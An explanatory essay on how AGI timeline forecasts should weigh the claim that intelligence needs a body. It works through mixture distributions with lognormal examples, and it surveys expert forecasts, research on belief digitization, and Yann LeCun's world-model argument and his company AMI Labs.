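# How forecasts of AGI should weigh the claim that intelligence needs a body

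## AGI forecasts and the claim that intelligence needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Experts' forecasts of when it will be built range from next year to after 2100, and governments, investors and AI companies plan around them. Some researchers think many of these forecasts overlook the need for a body, or at least for direct experience of the physical world. In their view, intelligence grows out of that experience, so a system that has only handled text and other data on a computer cannot become generally intelligent. Someone who finds this plausible but isn't sure of it has to decide how far it should move the date they expect.

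### How to read an AGI forecast

A careful AGI forecast is a date distribution, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about "human/high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2107.

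Researchers have since moved their dates much earlier, but the forecast's lopsided shape is still informative. The median is 26 years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 47 years after the median. The probability rises from 40% to 50% in six years (2054 to 2060) but takes nineteen years to rise from 80% to 90%. AGI can't arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can arrive, so more of the uncertainty is on the late side. Forecasters call that side the right tail, and call it fat when it holds a substantial share of the probability.

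A fat tail is also why forecasters usually quote a median instead of an average. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), let respondents pick any year up to 5000, or "never". Half of the respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI chose one before 2040. The average of the same answers was 2081 because a minority picked very distant years.

Even a median can mislead when it travels alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a headline median of 2050, from a panel of experts who answered in April and May 2026. But the experts gave that year on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, and the typical expert put the chance of that at 80%. Given arrival this century, they saw a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiply through by 80% and the picture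 changes: roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, and a last 20% for the next century or never. On those numbers the chance of AGI doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines typical answers to separate questions.)

When people quote a single year from an AGI forecast, it matters whether that year is the most likely one or the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Several newspapers took the title as a confident prediction and later reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that reporters had compared the year it once thought most likely with a newer median. In a distribution with a long right tail, the most likely year usually comes well before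 the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out and late 2030 in January 2026, while his colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035.

The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, which leaves the same range of probability for 2028 or later. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND likewise advised planners to use forecasts to lay out scenarios rather than to optimise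 around a single date.

### Why a body might matter

The necessity claim is that nobody can build AGI without giving it a body or direct experience of the physical world. Its main support, which is hard to dispute, is that every agent people agree is generally intelligent has a body.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) built on that observation in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, following an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI. They argued that humans and animals are existence proofs that a body may play a crucial part in general intelligence. They extended intelligence beyond language to include any adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. By that standard many animals are intelligent, and evolution links the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the more advanced behaviour of people. They therefore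 hypothesised that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. Such agents would also need memory, quick adaptation, and ways to reorganise their own control systems over time.

Fellous and colleagues also proposed a mechanism, in which an agent that explores freely, changes its surroundings and feels the consequences can learn to understand those surroundings. That understanding gives it meaningful rewards and punishments, which lead to behaviour flexible enough to keep working when the environment changes. They allowed that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggested that a body may be the key to actual general intelligence.

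Every general intelligence found in nature has a body, but this is only weak evidence that intelligence needs one. Evolution only makes organisms, so nature would contain no bodiless minds even if such minds were possible. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) made a similar objection and offered a rival explanation, that survival produced intelligence because it is a very hard, very long task in a rich and changing environment. They argued that a hard enough task in a rich enough digital environment could also produce it. They did think an agent needs grounding, meaning some consistent tie between its symbols and a reality outside them. An LLM agent that works on the internet, tries things and sees what happens could have that.

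Ma and Narayanan nevertheless expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to create. This matters to forecasters because a body could be the quickest route to artificial intelligence even if intelligence doesn't require one.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and he thinks there is good evidence that human concepts rest on movement and sensation. But he also notes that human intelligence is a sample of one, and he concludes that the strong claim, that a disembodied system cannot be generally intelligent, goes beyond the available evidence. His conclusion is useful because he is sympathetic to the idea that bodies matter, and it seems about right. The evidence about human concepts is a reason to take the strong claim seriously,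 but it leaves the claim far from certain.

People mean different things by the claim that intelligence needs a body. In the strongest version, AGI needs a physical robot. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, come close to this view. They describe systems with a physical presence that interact with their surroundings in real time, and they call real-world interaction essential for getting from narrow AI to AGI. A milder version requires only a simulated body. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if the agent has a body with physical constraints and can sense and act on the physics of its world, so their hypothesis could come true entirely inside a computer. The weakest version requires no body, only training on video and sensor data. Some defenders of the claim would say that such training doesn't address their objection. Bakshi cites the cognitive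 scientist Stevan Harnad, who argues that a model trained on pictures has only swapped one kind of statistical code for another. If AGI needs a robot, it also needs more than text, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the weakest version is always at least as probable as the strongest. It should also add the least delay, since developers already train models on images and sound. A forecast that gives the claim a 30% probability is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which version it means.

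### Necessary by definition, or necessary as a cause

Another ambiguity is worse for forecasts. Some definitions of AGI make robots necessary because they include physical tasks, just as a triathlete has to be able to swim because swimming is part of a triathlon. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes fixing a roof and turning a patient in bed, so a machine that can't do those things doesn't meet the definition, however clever it is.

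The causal claim is that without a body, even purely mental abilities such as planning or legal reasoning will never fully develop, much as old advice holds that nobody can write a good novel without having lived a little. Having a body is not part of the test. Fellous and colleagues' mechanism concerns this causal claim.

If a system matched experts at every desk job but could not fold a towel, someone whose definition of AGI includes robotics would say that it isn't AGI yet. Someone who makes the causal claim, that intelligence can't develop without a body, has to say that no such system can exist. Progress on desk work is therefore evidence against the causal claim, but it doesn't affect the definition.

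The claim that intelligence needs a body often appears alongside a definition of AGI that includes physical abilities. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) makes the causal claim when it lists embodiment as one of four foundations that LLMs lack, along with symbol grounding, causality and memory. It also includes sensorimotor control among the abilities a practical AGI should have, which makes part of the body a matter of definition. Other forecasters leave physical abilities out of the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel judged AGI only on non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the term for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus has AGI questions with and without a robotics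 test.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task, including physical ones, so that date already includes whatever time the respondents expected robotics to take. Suppose a forecaster wants a date for AGI in the cognitive sense, has read that intelligence needs a body, and adds fifteen years because robots are hard. The resulting forecast of 2062 counts the time for robotics twice. Adding years also moves the date in the wrong direction, because a machine that can do every task can do all the mental ones. By the respondents' own estimate, the cognitive milestone should come no later than 2047, and quite possibly sooner.

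Forecasters can mistakenly push back the date for AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defined it, because today's robots are clumsy. That definition doesn't require a robot, so clumsy robots can delay that kind of AGI only if AI needs a body to become intelligent.

A forecaster also cannot work out how many years the need for robots adds by subtracting one survey's date from another's, because different people answered different questions in different years. The 2023 respondents, whose target included physical work, gave 2047. The 2026 panel, whose target left it out, gave 2050, and even that date assumed arrival this century. Wording alone can outweigh every other difference. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that can do every task.

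A forecaster can settle the definitional question by picking a definition and using it consistently. It is harder to decide how the causal claim should change their dates, because nobody knows whether it is true. Suppose a forecaster defines AGI as covering only cognitive tasks, and their median date would be 2035 if bodies turned out not to matter. They give the causal claim a credence (a probability) of 30%, and think that if it is true, it will delay AGI by about twenty years. They might stay at 2035 because the claim is probably false, move to 2055 to be safe, or add 30% of twenty years and say 2041. These answers span two decades, even though they all start from the same beliefs.

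## How partial belief in the claim becomes a date distribution

Someone who gives the necessity claim a 30% chance can make one forecast assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. If it is true, AGI probably comes late. If it is false, a forecast that never mentioned bodies needs no change. The two forecasts can then be averaged year by year, with weights of 30% and 70%, to give what statisticians call a mixture. This is better than staying at 2035, moving to 2055 or settling on 2041, since each of those reduces the two cases to a single date.

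### The formula

The averaging follows from the law of total probability. When exactly one of several cases must hold, the chance of an event is its chance in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case and added up. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used this law to argue that nobody should take a tiny risk estimate at face value. If a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of some catastrophe, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

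The necessity claim can take the place of the report's argument. Let p be the forecaster's credence in the claim, F1(t) the chance of AGI by year t if a body is needed, and F0(t) the chance by the same year if it isn't. The overall chance of AGI by year t is then:

F(t) = p × F1(t) + (1 − p) × F0(t)

Suppose AGI has a 22% chance of arriving within ten years if it needs a body and a 78% chance if it doesn't. If the probability p that it needs a body is 0.3, the overall chance is 0.3 × 22% plus 0.7 × 78%, or about 61%. Repeating this calculation for every year produces a date distribution.

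Forecasters who run simulations can get the same result by tossing a weighted coin before each run. Brendan Halstead did something like this in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He worried that the group's model might be missing bottlenecks in the last stretch of progress, from AI that can take over coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, so he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for that stretch. Forecasters could model the necessity claim the same way, with p in place of the 25% and a much longer delay.

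A forecaster has to estimate F1 separately. Adding the time it would take to develop good robots from scratch to F0 doesn't work, because companies are already working on robots alongside everything else.

### A worked example

The example uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. AGI is then as likely to take more than twice the median time as it is to take less than half of it. A lognormal suits this example because it rules out dates in the past and leaves some probability for very late ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that "AGI timelines are very lognormal". He argued that companies can't keep multiplying their computing power after 2030 the way they have so far. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he expects its chance of arriving in any given year to drop.

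Some people think the shape isn't lopsided or wide enough. In an online forum thread, *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines*, one commenter called the lognormal "a good first guess" but thought its tails were too small at both ends. Another proposed "A mixture of log-normals", which this example builds.

Suppose the median waiting time for AGI is 5 years if no body is needed and 20 years if one is. In both cases, the natural logarithm of the waiting time has a standard deviation of 0.9, so about two-thirds of the probability falls between 2 and 12 years in the first case and between 8 and 49 years in the second. The table shows how many years it takes for the chance of AGI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

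| Credence in the claim (p) | 10% chance | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| 0.1 | 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| 0.3 | 1.9 years | 7.2 years | 33 years |
| 0.6 | 2.6 years | 11.8 years | 48 years |
| 1 | 6.3 years | 20 years | 63 years |

Raising credence in the claim from zero to 30% moves the 10th percentile later by about four months, the median by a little over two years, and the 90th percentile by 17 years.

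The five-year median is a round number chosen for illustration, and some forecasters would find it far too long. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. A forecaster with that outlook might put the median for AGI at 18 months if no body is needed and keep the extra 15 years if one is. A 30% credence that a body is needed then moves the overall median from 18 months to about 29 months, and the 90th percentile from just under 5 years to more than 24. The sooner someone expects AGI without that requirement, the more the late end of their forecast depends on whether a body is needed.

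F0 must assume that the claim is false, but a published forecast may already give the claim some weight. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI able to take over coding would arrive by January 2030, and nearly a 90% chance by January 2035. He thought that was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". A neglected need for bodies could be one of them. If a forecast already includes a 30% credence in the claim, using it as F0 and mixing in another 30% gives the forecast of someone with a 51% credence. In the example, this moves the median to 10.2 years when it should have stayed at 7.2.

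The formula works for any number of cases. Each case gets its own date distribution and weight, and the weights must add up to 1. The cases also must not overlap. Stronger versions of the necessity claim imply the weaker ones, so their probabilities can't all be used directly as weights. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AGI needs at least a simulated body and a 10% chance that it needs a real one, the weights should be 70% for needing no body, 20% for needing only a simulated body, and 10% for needing a real one. With medians of 5, 10 and 40 years respectively and the same spread as before, the overall median is 6.6 years and the 90th percentile is about 30. The formula can also include a case in which AGI never arrives, where the chance of AGI by any year is zero.

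### Why the late dates move most

If AGI arrives within the next two years, it will almost certainly have done so without needing a body, because the body-needed forecast gives only about a 0.5% chance of arrival that early. The mixture's early probabilities are therefore about 70% of those in the body-not-needed forecast. The mixture reaches 10% when the body-not-needed forecast reaches about 14%. That forecast is climbing steeply by then, so it takes only around four months to go from 10% to 14%.

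At late dates, almost all of the body-not-needed case's probability has already been counted. That case contributes at most 70% of the total, so the mixture can't reach 90% until the body-needed case adds another 20 percentage points. Those 20 points are two-thirds of the body-needed case's 30%, a share it reaches after about 30 years. A few very late dates in the body-not-needed case push the 90th percentile to 33 years.

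Ord and colleagues noticed the same pattern in risk estimates. Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but it can make an estimate of one in a billion many times larger. In the AGI example, the chance that AGI is more than 50 years away is 0.5% if intelligence doesn't need a body. A 30% credence in the claim that it does raises this chance to 5%, about ten times as much, but raises the chance that AGI is more than five years away only from 50% to 63%.

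The lognormal accounts for part of the effect, because its uncertainty in years grows with its median. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 14 years if a body isn't needed and 57 years if it is. The AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data should make its forecasts more certain. The group replied that it usually should, but that if the data pointed to later dates, the group might become less confident because the uncertainty would be "smeared out over more years".

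Mixing fattens the tail even without any help from the lognormal. Imagine that the chance of AGI were the same every year for as long as it hadn't arrived: about 13% a year if no body is needed and 3.4% a year if one is. The medians would again be 5 and 20 years. With p at 0.3, the overall chance for the coming year is 10%. For a year two decades from now, assuming AGI hasn't arrived before then, it is less than 6%, and four decades from now it is less than 4%. The yearly chance never changes within either case. It falls overall because the longer AGI takes, the more likely it is that the slow case was the true one. (A forecaster who actually lived through those years would have to revise p for the same reason.)

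This is a standard result in the study of how long things last, where researchers use mixtures to describe groups with different death or failure rates. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states the result for two constant rates, where the failure rate of the mixture keeps falling and approaches the lower of the two.

A single lognormal can't quite reproduce this shape. If it matched the mixture's 10th percentile and median at p = 0.3, it would reach 90% after about 27.5 years, more than five years too early. The mixture has one peak, in the first few years, then declines and flattens out very slowly. Because there is no second hump around year 20, a reader could easily miss that the curve combines two quite different forecasts.

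### Adding the whole delay

Some ways of adjusting a forecast are quicker than averaging two curves. The table compares them with the mixture, using a credence of 0.3 for each.

| Method | 10% chance | Median | 90% chance | Chance within 5 years | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.9 years | 7.2 years | 33 years | 37% | 5% |
| Add the full 15 years to every date | 16.6 years | 20 years | 31 years | 0% | 1.5% |
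| Add 0.3 × 15 years to every date | 6.1 years | 9.5 years | 20 years | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Drop the claim | 1.6 years | 5 years | 16 years | 50% | 0.5% |

Adding the full 15 years means forecasting as if the claim were certainly true, although the forecaster thinks it is probably false. It moves the median to 20 years and leaves no chance of AGI within 15 years, compared with 73% under the mixture.

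The worst mistake is to give AGI zero probability of arriving soon. Ord and colleagues point out that a report can show a catastrophe to be impossible only on the assumption that everything in the report is correct. Likewise, someone may have good reasons to think that AGI can't arrive soon if it needs a body, but those reasons don't apply if it doesn't need one, and that case still has 70% of the probability.

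Shifting the forecast later doesn't make it more cautious. The whole curve moves to the right without widening, so the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles stays at 14 years, compared with 31 years in the mixture. As a result, the shifted forecast is much too late at the early end and slightly too early at the late end. It puts the chance that AGI takes more than 50 years at 1.5%, when the forecaster's own beliefs imply 5%.

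A fixed shift is right when p is close to 1 and the length of the delay is well known. If a law required every company to test an AGI for exactly two years before releasing it, a forecaster who expected companies to obey could add two years to every release date. The conditions don't have to hold perfectly. Suppose the forecaster were 95% sure that AGI needed a body, and knew the delay would then be exactly 15 years. The correct median would be 19.7 years, and a fixed shift would miss it by three months.

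Being sure of the claim isn't enough to justify the shift if the delay is uncertain. Even at p = 1, the worked example gives a 6% chance of AGI within 5 years and a 90th percentile of 63 years, while the shift gives 0% and 31 years. Neither condition currently holds, since the necessity claim is far from certain and nobody has been able to measure the delay.

### Adding a fraction of the delay

With a 30% chance of a 15-year delay, the mixture's median moves from 5 years to 7.2. Multiplying the delay by p gives an expected delay of 4.5 years, but adding that to the original median gives 9.5 years, which is too high.

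Multiplying the delay by the probability that a body is needed works for means. In the example, the mean waiting time is about 7.5 years if no body is needed and 30 years if one is, a difference of 22.5 years. Thirty percent of that is 6.7 years, and adding it to 7.5 gives 14.2, which is exactly the mean of the mixture. This is the right calculation for someone who pays a fixed cost every year until AGI arrives and wants to know the expected total.

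Adding p times the delay to the earlier median doesn't generally give the combined median, which depends on how the two distributions overlap. Suppose AGI would arrive in exactly 5 years if intelligence doesn't need a body and in exactly 20 if it does. At p = 0.3, there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives in year 5, so the median is 5. Adding 30% of the delay gives 9.5, a date on which the forecaster is sure AGI won't arrive. At p = 0.6, the true median is 20, but the rule gives 14. The rule can therefore make the median too early or too late, although in the worked example it always makes it too late.

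Adding 30% of the delay to the body-not-needed median produces a larger error when the delay is longer. If the body-needed median were 50 years instead of 20, this method would give an overall median of 18.5 years, but the correct figure is 8.1. Even if AGI would never arrive in the body-needed case, the overall median would be only 8.3 years, because the body-not-needed case is enough to bring the total probability to 50% by then. At a credence of 30%, then, people can disagree about whether the delay would be 15 years or forever and still agree about the median to within about a year. They would disagree much more about the late dates. The longer delay moves the 90th percentile from 33 years to 74, and if AGI never came in the body-needed case, there would be no 90th percentile.

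The forecaster who had a median of 2035, a 30% credence and an expected delay of twenty years should use the same calculation. With a spread of 0.9, the mixture's median is around 2038, about three years earlier than the 2041 reached by adding 30% of the delay to the original median.

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain where the multiplication comes from. They compared two ways to average epidemic forecasts. The first averages the probabilities that the forecasts give to a fixed value, such as a date, which produces a mixture. The second averages the values at which the forecasts reach a fixed percentile, such as the median. Averaging the medians of the two AGI cases with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 9.5 years, the same answer as adding 30% of the delay.

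Averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities always give the same mean, but they can give very different spreads. Howerton and colleagues' example combines two bell curves with equal weights, one centred on 100 cases of a disease and the other on 120. Averaging the percentiles produces a single bell curve centred on 110, while averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks. In the AGI example, averaging the percentiles puts the 10th percentile at 3 years and the 90th at 30, compared with 1.9 and 33 when the probabilities are averaged. Averaging the percentiles also lowers the chance of AGI within 5 years from 37% to 24%.

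According to Howerton and colleagues, the right way to average forecasts depends on why they differ. If each forecast is a noisy attempt to describe the same distribution, averaging percentiles makes sense because the errors partly cancel. Averaging probabilities makes sense if the forecasts describe alternative possible futures, as they do here, because AGI either needs a body or it doesn't.

The law of total probability determines how to combine F1 and F0, because each applies only if its own case is true. The resulting mixture can be too wide only if p, F1 or F0 is wrong. Howerton and colleagues report that averaging the probabilities from differing forecasts gives a result that isn't well calibrated and tends to be too spread out, even if each forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it predicts. But their result is about rival forecasts of the same thing,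 each of which is supposed to be right as it stands, so it doesn't show that mixing F1 and F0 exaggerates uncertainty.

### Dropping the claim because it is probably false

A forecaster who gives the claim a credence of 30% should still include it in the forecast. Keeping the original forecast because the claim is probably false lowers the median, the number that people quote, only from 7.2 years to 5, so the mistake is hard to spot. But it also lowers the 90th percentile from 33 years to 16, and the chance that AGI takes more than 30 years from 11% to about 2%.

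There is good evidence that people make this kind of mistake. In Johnson and Hill's *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (2017), participants predicted how the US stock market would move over three months. In one experiment, they read that analysts saw a 70% chance of one policy and a 30% chance of another. When neither policy was likely to lift the market, participants predicted an average rise of 0.33%. When only the 70% policy was likely to lift it, they predicted 3.57%. When only the 30% policy was likely to lift it, they predicted 0.37%, almost the same as if that policy couldn't happen. Judging by their other answers, they should have predicted about 1.75%.

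Participants may simply have given the single most likely value, which would be a reasonable answer to a question about a future price. Johnson and Hill doubted this, because nearly everyone would have had to read the question that way. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it asked for the probability that the market would rise, which should take every possibility into account. Participants there gave the likelier policy about an 83% chance on average, so they knew it wasn't certain. Yet making the less likely policy good for the market raised their predictions only from 28.8% to 30.3%, when their own answers implied 37.6%.

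The participants were recruited online to answer short made-up problems, and professional forecasters might do better. Still, investing experience didn't protect participants from the mistake. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, found the same pattern across eight studies with varied tasks. They suggested that people do this because they find it hard to work out what would happen in several hypothetical worlds at once. If that is right, writing down F1 and F0 separately should help, because the forecaster can imagine one world at a time and then combine the results with arithmetic.

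In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord warns against planning only for the most likely case. He split one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term, which gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A plan that assumed arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would be wrong about two times in three. It would also leave no room to prepare for an earlier arrival or make use of a later one.

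A forecaster can reasonably drop the claim when p is very small. At p = 0.01, dropping it moves even the 90th percentile by only about five months, and few decisions could depend on that. But a credence below one half is not a good enough reason to drop it. A forecaster who rounds p to zero or one has a median of 5 years at a credence of 49% and 20 years at 51%. In the mixture, the same change moves the median from 9.8 years to 10.2.

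## The view that physical experience is needed, and how long its holders expect that to take

A forecaster who thinks the necessity claim is probably false will struggle to say when AGI would arrive if it were true. Forecasts by people who accept some version of the claim can help. If a researcher is almost certain that AI needs physical experience, their date for human-level AI is in effect an estimate for the case where the claim is true. A forecaster who gives the claim a 30% chance can still use that date for that case.

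The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He told WIRED (in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*) that the idea of extending LLMs to human-level intelligence is "complete nonsense".

### What a child sees and a language model doesn't

LeCun's favourite argument is that a small child has taken in about as much raw data by sight as a modern LLM gets from its training text. He went through the calculation with an investor in his company for Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the total is around 10^14 bytes. The LLM's training text is about the same size. It includes a large part of everything people have written, and a person would need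 some 400,000 years to read it.

Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people mostly write things down because they aren't obvious. People born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else without those 10^14 bytes of visual data, although they do touch things, hear them and move around. The calculation shows that LLMs trained on text miss an enormous source of data, but not that they need it.

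LeCun's better argument is about what a system can learn from its data. He says an intelligent agent has to predict the effects of its actions, which requires a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with a good world model can compare plans before acting, which LeCun thinks LLMs can't do.

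Babies seem to build such a model early. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that most six-month-olds don't yet know that every unsupported object falls, but ten-month-olds do. Between those ages, a baby in a high chair will throw toy after toy on the floor and watch. A helium balloon fascinates a child of that age because it doesn't fall.

Developers can't simply train an LLM-style system on video instead of text. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, which is feasible because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, it will fall, but you can't say in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel wastes resources on unpredictable details like that. LeCun told Gamble that he tried this approach for about ten years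 without success.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the system summarizes each scene, leaving out whatever can't be predicted, and another part predicts the next summary. He compares this to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules. The two parts have to learn together, and prediction becomes trivial if the first part produces the same summary for every scene. Much of the technical work goes into preventing this. The method also weakens the calculation about the four-year-old, because it deliberately discards a great many of the bytes counted there.

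None of this requires a robot. LeCun points out that astronomers learned to predict the planets without being able to push them. Gamble adds that objects fall and liquids flow in the same way whatever body is acting on them, so a system could learn physics from video and adapt to a particular machine afterwards. LeCun's intended uses include jet engines, chemical plants and patients' blood sugar. He was arguing for learning from video when he said "We need the real world" at Davos in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

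LeCun still thinks interaction matters, because a model can't learn what actions do unless its data includes actions. But a factory controller or another robot could take those actions. His claim is therefore close to the weakest version of the necessity claim, and weaker than the hypothesis of Fellous and colleagues, which requires agents to have at least a simulated body. Anyone who finds LeCun persuasive should add time for research on learning from physical data, but not for humanoid robots.

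### The reply that language models keep passing their limits

Critics have often said that LLMs would never do something that a later model then did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is no enthusiast for LLMs, gives an example in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). When he first asked ChatGPT for help with a compiler, it recommended functions that looked right but didn't exist. He writes in the same post that newer coding assistants don't give him that kind of trouble, and he calls this real progress. If text and feedback on a computer were enough to overcome the earlier limits, they may also be enough to overcome a lack of physical experience.

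LeCun told Gamble that reasoning in programming and mathematics is more or less symbol manipulation, so he expects LLMs to do well there. He doesn't expect this to carry over to planning or everyday common sense. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he asked why systems that win mathematical Olympiads can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can.

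He also thinks some of the progress is an illusion. Developers train LLMs on more and more of the questions people ask, so the models look cleverer without understanding the world any better. Then someone asks an unusual version of a question, and the model gives a silly answer.

The first answer is stronger because it makes a prediction. LeCun would be wrong if LLMs became reliable planners in messy everyday situations without learning from physical data. The second is much harder to test, since almost any success could be attributed to familiar questions. It also can't explain AI proofs of previously unproved mathematical conjectures, for which LeCun has to rely on his exemption for symbols.

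Driving is a less clear example than LeCun suggests. By Brooks's count, Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025, although people still helped the cars remotely when they got stuck. That falls short of LeCun's standard of a car that can drive anywhere unaided. Since Waymo's cars didn't learn to drive from text, their progress doesn't count against his view that AI needs physical data, but it does suggest that getting such data to work need not take indefinitely long.

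### LeCun's dates and his company

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he says this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and he avoids naming a year. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he had said world models might take about a decade to mature. In his lecture at Brown the following April, he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He added that reaching that level was almost certainly harder than people think, as it always had been in the past 70 years.

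At a summit in India in 2026, someone asked LeCun whether superintelligence would arrive soon. "Possibly not in mine," he said, apparently meaning his lifetime. His answer is hard to turn into an AGI date because he uses "superintelligence" for some of what other people call AGI. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised.

His remarks imply almost no chance of human-level AI before spring 2031, but give little basis for a forecast beyond that. If world models mature around 2035, human-level AI might follow soon afterwards or decades later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks today's systems are nowhere near AGI, but Kahn reports he expects it in five to ten years. Hassabis listed gaps at Davos such as long-term memory and continuous learning, but not the lack of a body.

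LeCun has now started a company based on his view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he quit in November 2025 after twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. The next month he set up Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2025) described its aim as systems that observe and interact with the physical environment as people do. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions were among the lead investors.

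The forecasting company FutureSearch has tried to predict when AMI will make progress. *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* starts from a list of dated facts about the company, running to August 2026, and weighs signs of an early release against signs of a late one. LeCun had said the first models would come quickly, and he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. His old lab at Meta also used to publish working models alongside its papers. The evidence for a late release was that AMI had so far published only theory and that its early applications went through partners, including an exclusive healthcare deal that would never lead to a public release.

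FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public product, model or API is March 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to June 2030. FutureSearch gives about a 40% chance that this first release comes in 2027.

It also gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the best LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. For that to happen, AMI must release a system, compare it with leading LLMs and not just with other world models, and win on a test that is widely recognised or independently verified. AMI's chief executive calls world models complementary to LLMs, so the company doesn't seem to be in a hurry to make that comparison.

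Given all those hurdles, 21% looks generous. If AMI has only about a 40% chance of releasing anything by the end of 2027, a 21% chance of winning means that it would win about half the time if it released in time. The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, so the high figure probably doesn't come from a bias in LeCun's favour.

Neither forecast gives a date for AGI. FutureSearch expects any win to come where LLMs are weakest, in areas such as physical reasoning and planning from video, and a win there wouldn't show that AGI needs world models. LeCun's idea also doesn't depend on AMI alone, because World Labs, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA are all building other kinds of world models. A slow start at AMI should therefore only slightly change a forecast that assumes AGI needs a body. If AMI's chief executive is right that world models can work alongside LLMs, developers also wouldn't have to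 start from scratch, which would shorten the delay.

### Brooks's much longer wait

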